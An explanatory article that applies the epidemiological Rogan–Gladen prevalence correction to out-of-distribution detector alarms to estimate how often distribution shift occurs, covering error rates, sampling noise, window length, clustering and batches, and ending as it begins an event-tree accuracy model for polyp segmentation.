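# Estimating how often distribution shift occurs from the alarms of out-of-distribution detectors

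## What a detector reports, and why counting its alarms misleads

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a street-scene classifier trained on daytime photographs may be given photographs taken at night. Accuracy can fall sharply, and the drop may not be apparent from the model's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, described classifiers that "fail silently", returning wrong answers with high confidence. Developers therefore often run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector alongside the model. The detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

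Detectors exist mainly to protect single decisions, where an alarm can hold back a prediction or send an image to a human reviewer. Taken together, their yes-or-no verdicts are also evidence about the shift frequency, p, which is the true share of inputs in a period that are shifted. An operator who knew p could judge how far to trust an accuracy figure from before deployment. The obvious estimate of p is the alarm rate, t, the share of verdicts that are alarms, but it is usually a bad estimate and can be several times too high when shifts are rare. Epidemiologists met the same problem with imperfect medical tests and had a correction by the 1970s. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) proposed applying that correction to the verdicts of OOD detectors.

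### Changed appearance and new classes

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift in images. Semantic shift introduces new categories, as when a classifier with no label for bicycles receives a picture of one. Covariate shift changes other features, such as the lighting when night falls, but keeps the categories the same. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also classes adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has deliberately altered to cause an error, as covariate shift.

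Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to changed appearance. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from several classifiers, treats an input as out-of-distribution only if its class is new. A known class in bad light counts as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that changed appearance also causes wrong predictions. They want the detector to reject every input the model gets wrong and keep the rest.

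The disagreement changes the shift frequency. Suppose 1% of a day's images show new classes and another 3% show known classes at night. Under *COOkeD*'s convention, the shift frequency that day is 1%, and an alarm on a night image is a mistake. If changed appearance also counts as shift, the frequency is 4%, and the same alarm is correct. An estimate therefore has to start with a definition of shift, and the detector's error rates have to use the same definition.

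### From a score to a verdict

One of the simplest scores is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. A neural classifier computes a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes. If a three-class model produces the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 for one image, the maximum is 0.94. If it produces 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for a second image, the maximum is 0.51. This score measures familiarity, so the alarm goes off when it is low. With a threshold of 0.70, only the second image raises an alarm. For other scores, such as the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour in the training set, the alarm goes off when the score is high.

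Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average maximum probability was 91%, far too high to be a sensible measure of confidence. Still, a randomly chosen real digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. With a classifier of small colour photographs and a set of unfamiliar scenes, the figure was 95%. So the score ranks inputs fairly well, but familiar and shifted inputs overlap in score, and any threshold will miss some shifted inputs and flag some familiar ones.

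Two probabilities describe those mistakes. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the probability of an alarm when the input is shifted. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the probability of an alarm when the input is not shifted. Developers measure both on calibration data, inputs whose true status they know. The difference TPR − FPR, called Youden's J, measures how well the detector distinguishes shifted from unshifted inputs, and 0 means it cannot distinguish them. Moving the threshold changes both rates together, so the rates have to come from the same threshold as the recorded verdicts. A benchmark figure that averages over all thresholds, like the 90% and 95% above, cannot replace them.

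The definitions here treat shifted inputs as the positive class, but many papers do the reverse, so published values need careful reading. Papers usually report "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the familiar images are the positives. The threshold lets 95% of them pass, and FPR95 is the share of shifted images that also pass. In the terms used here, that is a miss rate, 1 − TPR, at a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues give the same definition, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) instead treat the shifted examples as positive, so their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. In *Robust Uncertainty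 Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues reviewed the literature on this point and found unstated changes of convention between studies that cite one another.

### The alarm-rate equation

Take a trace, meaning the sequence of n verdicts from which someone wants one frequency estimate. A share p of the inputs is shifted, and a fraction TPR of those raise alarms. The remaining share, 1 − p, is familiar, and a fraction FPR of those raise alarms too. The expected alarm rate is the sum:

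t = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Suppose the trace contains 10,000 inputs, with p = 2%, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05. The detector raises alarms on 180 of the 200 shifted inputs and on 490 of the 9,800 familiar ones. The operator's log therefore contains 670 alarms, of which only 27% are correct. The alarm rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true frequency of shift.

Both error rates in this example are respectable. The trouble is that familiar inputs outnumber shifted ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high detection rate on the small one. The same detector gives very different logs as p changes:

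| True shift frequency | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 5.0% | none |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 5.2% | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 4% | 360 | 480 | 8.4% | 43% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 22% | 82% |
| 60% | 5,400 | 200 | 56% | 96% |

Counting alarms also distorts trends. When the shift frequency doubles from 2% to 4%, the alarm count rises by only a quarter. This detector's alarm rate equals the true frequency only at p = 1/3. The rate is too high below that value and too low above it, where missed shifts outnumber false alarms.

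Even an almost perfect test can make a condition look nearly twice as common as it is. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example in which an antibody test catches every true case and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1% of people are truly positive, the expected share of positive results is nearly 2%.

Detector benchmarks tend to obscure this because their test sets contain far more shift than most deployments would. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one shifted example for every five familiar ones. On that mixture, 78% of the alarms from the detector above would be correct. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a large image dataset for research on OOD detection, calls the customary rejection of 5% of good data "typically unacceptable" in real applications and asks researchers to report results at 1% too. In the worked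 example, the 1% threshold would cut false alarms from 490 to 98, but it would also catch fewer of the 200 shifted inputs.

### Inverting the equation

Collecting the terms in p turns the alarm-rate equation into t = FPR + J · p. This is a straight line that runs from FPR, when nothing is shifted, to TPR, when everything is. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p̂ = (t − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

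The subtraction removes the alarm rate that a stream with no shift would produce. Dividing by J is necessary because each percentage point of real shift adds only J percentage points to the alarm rate. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

The name comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (*American Journal of Epidemiology*, 1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Epidemiologists call the detection rate "sensitivity" and 1 − FPR "specificity". Rosin and colleagues also cite a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass and a 1979 paper by Marchevsky in connection with the method.

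Rogan and Gladen also said that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which means J must exceed 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes wrong when J is 0. Shifted and familiar inputs then raise alarms equally often, so the alarm rate is the same whatever the true frequency p and gives no information about it. The formula also divides by zero. It still works when J is negative, because a detector that reliably raises alarms more often on familiar inputs than on shifted ones is informative once its user knows this, though hardly anyone would deploy it.

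A small positive J makes the estimate imprecise. When the error rates are known, the standard error of the estimate is √(t(1 − t)/n) / J. In the worked example, where J = 0.85, it is about 0.3 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 2%. With J = 0.2, the same sampling noise would be multiplied by 5 instead of about 1.2.

Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula in evaluating AI systems. In its study, the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers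 were similar. The paper measures the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and uses them to correct the share of similar pairs in a much larger set.

### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The formula gives a negative estimate when the alarm rate is below FPR and an estimate above 1 when the alarm rate is above TPR. In a short trace, chance alone can produce such estimates. With 100 inputs and the rates of the worked example, the expected number of alarms is 6.7, but about one trace in five will contain four or fewer. With four alarms, the estimate is (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −1.2%.

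Chance is a poor explanation for a negative estimate when the trace is long. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 300 alarms. The estimate is −2.4%, about nine standard errors below zero if FPR really is 0.05, so FPR is almost certainly not 0.05. Edwards and colleagues treat such cases as a constraint on the error rates: no value of p could have produced that alarm rate with both assumed error rates, so at least one of the two is wrong for this deployment.

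Confusing which class is positive can have the same effect. Suppose a detector has a published FPR95 of 30%. If familiar inputs were the positives, its false-alarm rate is 0.05 and its detection rate is 0.70, so an alarm rate of 6.7% gives an estimate of 2.6%. If a reader mistakes the 30% for the false-alarm rate and the 95% for the detection rate, the same alarm rate gives −36%. Youden's J is 0.65 on either reading, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

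Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million surveys and got impossible values in 4% of them, a share that depends on the scenarios they chose. They also mention an Australian study of a stomach bacterium that reported only raw rates, where correction would have made the estimates for two age groups negative. They advise that in such a case it may be better not to correct until someone has determined whether the error rates apply.

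The warning works in only one direction. If a stream contains no shift but the detector's false-alarm rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.07 since calibration, the estimate is +2.4%, which is believable but entirely spurious.

Estimates are usually truncated, with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. This makes a single report presentable, but it biases the average upward when shift is rare, because it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones. For traces of 100 inputs with no shift and FPR = 0.05, the truncated estimates average about 1%. Rosin and colleagues found this bias in their simulations when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity 95% or less. Without truncation, the bias stayed below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario. An operator who plans to average over many windows should therefore keep the raw values, including negative ones, and truncate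 only the final average, if at all.

Truncation also hides how far out of range the estimate was. In a North Carolina antibody study that Rosin and colleagues reanalysed, 24 of 2,973 people (0.81%) tested positive, while the false-positive rate in the validation samples was 1.08%. The formula gives −0.28%, and the published estimate is 0%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 1.00%. The interval is the useful part of the result, because a zero alone would suggest that the survey had ruled out infection.

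### Inputs, batches and episodes

The formula gives a share of the units the detector classifies, which may be single observations or batches. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several software packages for monitoring and notes that PyTorch-OOD scores single observations, unlike the methods in Alibi-Detect and NannyML. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues worked with single images and with batches of up to 64. A batch gives a detector more evidence, so the detector often makes fewer errors.

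Using batches requires an assumption about how shift arrives. In their main experiments every batch was either wholly familiar or wholly shifted, which they defend by arguing that the shifts that matter in practice come in clusters. That is plausible for video but less so, as they concede, for a cloud service that collects requests from unrelated users. When they tried mixed batches, the errors grew so much that estimates from single images were more accurate. Part of the difficulty is that the share of batches containing shifted inputs can differ from the share of inputs that are shifted. If 2% of inputs are shifted and they all arrive together, about 2% of batches of 32 are affected. If the same inputs are scattered at random, 48% of the batches contain at least one, so reading the batch frequency as an input frequency could give an answer wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

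Counting episodes of shift is harder still. An operator may want to know how many times shift began, as with a camera that fogged over on three mornings, but neither the Rogan–Gladen estimator nor a count of runs of consecutive alarms gives that number. If errors are independent, 10,000 familiar inputs at FPR = 0.05 produce about 475 runs of false alarms, and a single episode of 200 shifted inputs at TPR = 0.90 produces about 19 runs. Yanagawa and Gladen (1984), in *Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test*, studied a similar problem in medicine, where researchers test people at two points in time and infer how many fell ill or recovered in between. The apparent rates of illness and recovery differ substantially from the true ones.

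An estimate of how often shift occurs also doesn't identify which alarms are correct. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) makes the same point about patients, since its method estimates the average prevalence in a group but provides much less information about any one member. In the worked example, an operator can infer that about 180 of the 670 alarms are correct and that about 20 shifted inputs raised no alarm, but still has to inspect the inputs to find them.

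All of this rests on three assumptions about the error rates. First, the operator must know TPR and FPR precisely enough, which is hardest when shift is rare. Second, the rates must be the same in deployment as at calibration. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues state this assumption for detectors, and Edwards and colleagues require it of medical tests. Third, the shifts in the calibration data must resemble the ones that occur in deployment, because TPR can only be estimated from examples of shift. The operator may not yet know what those deployment shifts are.

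## Five image datasets with simulated deployment streams

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues released their study as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2026. They built image streams in which they controlled how often shift occurred, ran detectors on them, and compared the corrected estimate of that frequency with the true value. The estimate is an input to an event tree that calculates a model's expected accuracy and cost, but the experiments also test the estimate separately.

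### The trace as a queue

The method keeps the n most recent verdicts in a queue. Each new input's verdict replaces the oldest one, and the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the updated alarm rate into a new estimate. The estimate is unreliable until the queue is full, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a pilot study, which also supplies a starting value for p.

Each window gets its own correction, which uses no evidence from earlier windows. The alternative is Bayesian updating, which accumulates evidence across windows. Separate correction follows changes in the shift frequency more quickly but gives noisier estimates. Epidemiologists also use separate corrections when they track an outbreak. For example, the simulation study *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026) corrects each week's share of positive tests on its own.

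Successive estimates from a queue are not independent, because each new verdict replaces only one of the n verdicts in the queue. With n = 1,000 and J = 0.75, that changes the estimate by at most 0.13 percentage points. Fifty high estimates in a row therefore give an operator little more evidence than the first one did. Estimates are independent only if their windows don't overlap.

### Datasets and detectors

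Each dataset contains pictures from several settings. For most datasets, the researchers trained a model on one setting and treated the others as shifted. NICO++ has 230,000 images in 60 classes, grouped by surroundings such as grass, rock or water. Office-Home has 15,500 images, a mix of product photographs, art and clip art. Office-31 has 4,110 images from different types of camera. CCT has 243,187 photographs from camera traps at different sites. The fifth dataset has 1,323 colonoscopy images from several medical centres, and the model has to outline the polyps in them.

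In all five datasets, the appearance of the images changes but the categories do not, so the study counts covariate shift as distribution shift. *COOkeD* counts only new classes as shift, and by that definition the true frequency in these streams would be zero. The changes are still severe. On NICO++, for example, the classifier's accuracy was about 94% in the familiar setting and about 25% in the others.

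The researchers compared six detectors. Two use scores already described, the maximum softmax probability and the distance to the nearest training example (kNN). Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and energy is a score computed from its raw outputs. GradNorm measures how much the entropy would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. Typicality uses a separate generative model to estimate how probable the image is.

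The paper reports each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J. The table shows the best detector for each dataset and the factor 1/J by which the correction multiplies any error in the alarm rate.

| Dataset | Best detector | Balanced accuracy | J | 1/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | kNN | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| NICO++ | Maximum softmax | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
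| Office-31 | Typicality | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Office-Home | GradNorm | 0.61 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Polyps | kNN | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.61 corresponds to a J of only 0.22. No detector was best on every dataset. Typicality had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on Office-31 but 0.52 on NICO++, where J is 0.04 and the correction would multiply errors by 25. The study used the best detector for each dataset, but an operator would have to choose one from calibration data, before knowing which shifts will occur in deployment.

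To cover a wider range of quality, the researchers also created synthetic detectors, whose verdicts are random draws with chosen error rates. They varied TPR and 1 − FPR independently from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the 55 combinations with a balanced accuracy above 0.5.

The streams consisted of batches of 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 images. Shifts were Bernoulli events that affected whole batches, and each batch had the same chance of being shifted, regardless of earlier batches.

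### Errors in the estimated frequency

With synthetic detectors, the average error in the estimated frequency was typically no more than 0.1 when balanced accuracy exceeded about 0.75. With real detectors and batches of 32, at least one detector per dataset generally had an error below 0.1. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently accurate detector allows a precise estimate of how often shift occurs.

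Whether an error of 0.1 is precise depends on p. If half of all inputs are shifted, the estimate would be 40% or 60%, and an operator could tell from either that the deployment looks very different from the training data. If 1% are shifted, the error is ten times the true frequency, and an operator who always answered "zero" would be off by only 0.01. In the study's related test of accuracy estimates, the simulated frequencies run from 0 to 1 in steps of about 0.11, so they don't include 1% or 2%, where many operators would most like an answer.

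The threshold of 0.75 also depends on the length of the trace. A synthetic detector's error rates are known exactly, so chance is the only source of error in those simulations. The paper gives no trace length for them, but a rough estimate is 50 to 60 verdicts, the length at which chance alone produces an average error of 0.1 when TPR = 0.75 and FPR = 0.25. With 1,000 verdicts, the same detector would have an average error of about 0.02, and one with a balanced accuracy of only 0.60 would have about 0.06. A weak detector can therefore give a usable estimate if its error rates are known and the trace is long enough.

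Real detectors add a second source of error because their false-alarm and detection rates have to be measured. The researchers measured each detector's rates on some of the shifted settings and checked them on the others. The false-alarm rate carried over well on all five datasets, but the detection rate carried over consistently only on NICO++ and CCT. The error in the detection rate was large on Office-31 with single images and on Office-Home at every batch size. On the polyp images it was moderate and fell as batches grew.

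Errors in the assumed TPR and FPR affect the estimate differently. Suppose a detector has an assumed TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.15, and the true shift frequency p is 5%. If the real TPR is 0.70, the estimate averages 3.7%. If the TPR is right but the real FPR is 0.17, the estimate averages 7.5%. An error of 20 percentage points in TPR therefore biases the estimate less than an error of 2 points in FPR, because the effect of a TPR error is proportional to p, while the effect of an FPR error is proportional to 1 − p, the share of familiar inputs. At p = 50%, the TPR error has the larger effect, and the two estimates average about 37% and 51%.

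The pattern of errors in the study is therefore favourable when shifts are rare, because the false-alarm rate matters most then. But the familiar test images came from the same setting as the familiar validation images, so the false-alarm rate was unlikely to change between them. It is more likely to change during a deployment that runs for months.

### Sampling noise when the error rates are known

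The standard error given earlier for known error rates rests on the assumption that verdicts are independent. The number of alarms then follows a binomial distribution, so the alarm rate has variance t(1 − t)/n, and dividing by J divides that variance by J²:

Var(p̂) = t(1 − t) / (n · J²)

Edwards and colleagues give the same expression for known error rates and trace it to Rogan and Gladen's original paper.

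With p = 0.05, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.15, J is 0.75 and the expected alarm rate is 0.1875. With 100 verdicts, the standard error is 0.052, about as large as the frequency being estimated, so an estimate of zero or 10% would not be unusual. With 1,000 verdicts, the standard error falls to 0.016, but a 95% interval still runs from roughly 2% to 8%.

For any p, t(1 − t) is at most 0.25, so 2,500/J² independent verdicts are always enough for a standard error of one percentage point. With the best detector, that is about 3,900 verdicts on NICO++ and about 52,000 on Office-Home. An error of one percentage point is too large when shift is very rare. If p is 0.01 in the worked example, reducing the standard error to a quarter of p takes nearly 38,000 verdicts.

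Balanced accuracy determines J but not t, so two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can give estimates of different precision. For example, a detector with TPR = 0.55 and FPR = 0.05 has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, as does one with TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.45. At p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the first detector and 3.2 for the second. When shift is rare, nearly all inputs are familiar, so the estimate is more precise if few of them raise alarms.

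A low false-positive rate is also important in disease surveys. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* calculates how many people a programme must test to judge whether prevalence is above or below 2%. With five survey sites and a test that detects 80% of cases, the programme must test about 1,300 people per site if the false-positive rate is 2%, and 400 if it is 0.1%. Improving the detection rate reduces the number much less. The detector threshold with the best balanced accuracy is therefore not necessarily the best one for estimating frequency.

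### How long the trace should be

A longer trace reduces noise but reflects older conditions. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues leave the choice of length to the application. A system that must stop as soon as risk exceeds a limit needs a short trace, while someone judging the long-run benefit of a deployment can use a long one.

The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that the shift frequency is constant within a window. Estimating the average frequency in the window doesn't require this assumption, because the alarm-rate equation is linear in p. If the frequency is 2% in half the window and 10% in the other half, the expected estimate is 6%, the true average. The assumption matters when an operator reads that average as the current frequency. If the queue holds 1,000 verdicts and the frequency jumps from 5% to 50%, the expected estimate is only 14% after 200 more inputs, and it does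 not reach 50% until all the old verdicts have left the queue.

For gradual change, the best length can be calculated. If p rises by v with each input, a window of n verdicts lags behind by about v·n/2. The squared lag grows with n², while the variance falls as 1/n. Their sum is smallest at

n = (2 · t(1 − t) / (J² · v²))^(1/3)

Fast changes in frequency are harder to track than slow ones, even with the best window length. In the worked example, if the frequency rises from 5% to 15% over 10,000 inputs, the best window is about 1,800 verdicts, with a lag of 0.9 percentage points and a standard error of 1.3 points. If the same rise takes only 1,000 inputs, the best window shrinks to about 390 verdicts, the lag grows to 1.9 points and the standard error grows to 2.7 points.

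The difficulty is that v is unknown. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) address this in a related problem, tracking the changing proportions of classes in an unlabelled stream. They correct each prediction with the inverse of the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes one class for another. With two classes, shifted and familiar, and a yes-or-no prediction, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a trace of length 1. In the worked example, a single input gives an estimate of 113% if it raises an alarm and −20% if it doesn't. These impossible values average out to the right frequency, but each is far too noisy to use, and Baby and colleagues show that the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

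They remedy this by averaging the single estimates over stretches in which the true proportions change slowly. The algorithms find those stretches from the stream itself, so users don't have to set a window length or know beforehand how much the proportions will change. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total squared error grows as T^(1/3) · V^(2/3), where T is the number of inputs and V is the total change in the proportions. The formula above gives the same growth for the best window length under steady drift. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, which for a detector means that its error rates are constant.

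Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest adaptive trace lengths as future work, along with exponentially decaying weights that make recent verdicts count more. Decaying weights still trade noise against recency. If each verdict counts 1% less than the one after it, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 199 verdicts, and the weighted average age of its verdicts is the same. A confidence interval for such an estimate has to account for the weights as well as the detector's mistakes. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, developed intervals for disease surveys that account for both survey weights and test errors. In their simulations, intervals from competing methods contained the true prevalence much less often than their stated confidence level.

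### When shifts arrive together

Real shifts are seldom independent events, because a single cause, such as an hour of fog or a hospital's new scanner, can affect many inputs in a row. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that shifts may not follow a Bernoulli distribution but call the distribution of events "of minor consequence", because they want to estimate the overall frequency of shifts over a period rather than judge individual inputs.

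This is correct for the average estimate. Suppose inputs arrive in blocks of 100, and each block is entirely shifted with probability 0.05 and otherwise entirely familiar. Every input still has a 5% chance of being shifted, so in the worked example the expected alarm rate and expected estimate are still 0.1875 and 5%, respectively.

Precision is more complicated, because "the frequency" can mean two things. It can be the share of inputs that were shifted in this particular trace, or it can be the underlying rate at which the environment produces shift, which an operator needs for a forecast. For independent shifts, the variance formula splits accordingly:

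t(1 − t)/(nJ²) = [p · TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − p) · FPR(1 − FPR)]/(nJ²) + p(1 − p)/n

The bracketed term comes from the detector's mistakes, and p(1 − p)/n comes from random variation in how many shifted inputs arrive. With 1,000 verdicts in the worked example, the mistakes alone give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and both sources together give 1.6. At this low frequency, false alarms cause about 96% of the noise from mistakes.

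If the detector's mistakes are independent, clustering leaves the bracketed term unchanged. The estimate then describes the share of shifted inputs in the trace as precisely as before, so the researchers' remark holds for that share. It doesn't hold for the underlying rate, because a thousand inputs now contain only ten blocks, and in 60% of such traces none of the ten is shifted. The estimate will then be close to zero, which is accurate for that trace but predicts the next one poorly.

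Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* gives the usual formula, 1 + ICC(m − 1), where m is the number of observations per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two members of a cluster are. For these blocks of verdicts the ICC is about 0.18, so the design effect is about 18. The standard error for the underlying rate rises from 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points, and the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same drop in effective sample size, and the added uncertainty about prevalence, for animals on the same farm.

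Mistakes can also cluster, which makes even the estimate for the trace itself less precise. If a detector raises a false alarm on one frame of a video, it will probably raise another on the next, nearly identical frame. If the mistakes have an ICC of 0.2 within runs of 50 frames, the design effect is 10.8, and the standard error for the share of shifted inputs in the trace rises from 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points. In the German survey, ICCs within sampling points were only 0.005 to 0.036, but with 50 people per point, even an ICC of 0.036 gives a design effect of 2.8. Consecutive frames from a fixed camera are likely to resemble each other far more than residents of the same town do.

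The study's synthetic detectors are built to make independent mistakes, so those simulations cannot show this effect. An operator can check for it by running the detector on familiar recordings in their original order. If the alarm count varies between stretches much more than it would under a binomial distribution, the simple formula understates the error.

### One verdict for a batch

Detectors are more accurate on batches than on single images, but they produce fewer outputs. Suppose there are 3,200 images, half of them shifted, in batches of 32 that are either all shifted or all familiar. A single-image detector that is correct 75% of the time on both kinds, with independent errors, estimates the share of shifted images with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A batch detector that is correct 95% of the time produces only 100 outputs and has a standard error of 2.4 points. It would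 have to be correct about 98% of the time to match the single-image detector's standard error.

If the single-image mistakes were independent, a majority vote among the 32 verdicts would be correct more than 99% of the time. A batch detector that reaches only 95% therefore suggests that mistakes within a batch are correlated, or that the batch score discards useful information. If the mistakes are correlated, the 1.5 points are too optimistic, and the batch detector may be the better choice. Disease researchers lose information in a similar way when they test mosquitoes in pools. *Current Gaps in Survey Design and Analysis for Molecular Xenomonitoring*, a review of such surveys, found only three studies that reported considering design effects when choosing their sample sizes.

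Batches also cause false alarms when their contents are not a random sample of the familiar data. Thirty-two consecutive frames of one street corner differ from a training set of many streets even though nothing has shifted. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Framework for Distributional Shift Detection Under Sample-Bias*, found that detectors based on statistical tests tend to fail under such bias, which they consider unavoidable in most practical systems. Comparing each batch only with the most similar training data typically raised balanced accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 and often eliminated the false alarms. Anyone measuring FPR for a frequency estimate should therefore assemble batches the way the deployment does, because randomly shuffled batches would give an FPR that is too low.

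Mixed batches sharply raised the errors in predicted accuracy in the 2025 study, and they are a problem for the estimator itself. TPR and FPR describe how the detector responds to batches that are 100% or 0% shifted, so neither rate applies to a batch that is 20% shifted. The correction would recover the share of shifted images if the probability of an alarm rose linearly with that share in each batch, but detectors have thresholds, so it does not. For example, a detector might never err on pure batches and raise an alarm when at least half of a batch of 32 is shifted. If 5% of images are shifted and scattered at random, it will almost never raise an alarm, and the estimate will be about zero. If 60% are shifted, about nine in ten batches will raise an alarm, and the estimate will be about 90%.

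### Tests of a whole window

A separate line of research tests whether a window of inputs comes from a different distribution than the training data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. The best overall ran the reference and new images through a classifier, then compared the two sets of outputs, class by class, with a standard statistical test. These tests compare whole distributions, so they do not determine whether any particular image is shifted.

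*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) proposes a test that is closer to a trace of alarms. The test sets ten confidence thresholds and calculates the smallest share of familiar images that should exceed each one. It raises an alarm when the shares in a window of images fall significantly below those bounds. With a ResNet50 network, it rated a shifted window more suspicious than an unshifted one 78% of the time for windows of 10 images, 95% for 50 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Comparing the window's average softmax score with that of the familiar data was less reliable, at 56% for 10 images and 88% for 1,000.

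The share of images below a confidence threshold is the alarm rate of a single-image detector, so the same record can be used to test whether any shift occurred and to estimate how often it occurred. Stronger evidence of shift can accompany a lower estimated frequency. For the detector with TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05, if 1,000 inputs produce 67 alarms, the estimated frequency is 2%, and false alarms alone would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time. If 100,000 inputs produce 5,200 alarms, the evidence of shift is stronger, but the estimated frequency is only 0.24%. A significant test result shows that p is probably not zero, but its strength depends on the size of the window as much as on the amount of shift.

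Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to a series of window tests, with each result treated as a batch verdict, can distort the estimate when windows mix shifted and unshifted images. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and recorded how often their best test detected the shift, averaged over many kinds of shift. With 100 images per window, the detection rates were 25%, 53% and 64%. The test was designed to have a 5% false alarm rate. With 64% as the TPR and 5% as the FPR, the correction gives an estimate of 34% for a stream in which 10% of the images in every window are shifted. The true share of shifted images is 10%, and the share of windows containing shift is 100%. With 1,000 images per window, the estimate for the same stream would be 62%.

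Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detecting outliers one at a time may work better in the 10% case. For a frequency estimate, this also avoids the problem of mixed windows. They leave open how to handle a continuous stream, in which neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated.

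## A polyp segmentation system: from shift frequency to expected accuracy and cost

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use their polyp model to show how the frequency of shift affects accuracy and cost. Polyps are growths on the bowel wall that can become cancerous. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites research in which a shift in medical centre or lighting significantly lowered polyp detection, even with training procedures meant to help models generalise.

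### The event tree

The method comes from aerospace and nuclear engineering, where analysts draw event trees to trace how one event leads to several possible outcomes. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. The simplest tree for a model has two steps. An image is shifted with probability p or familiar with probability 1 − p, and the model's prediction is then right or wrong, with a probability that depends on the first step. Adding the two paths that end in a right prediction gives the expected accuracy:

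accuracy = (1 − p) · A_F + p · A_S

A_F is the model's accuracy on familiar images, and A_S is its accuracy on shifted ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives p from unlabelled images during deployment, but A_F and A_S must be measured on labelled images collected beforehand.

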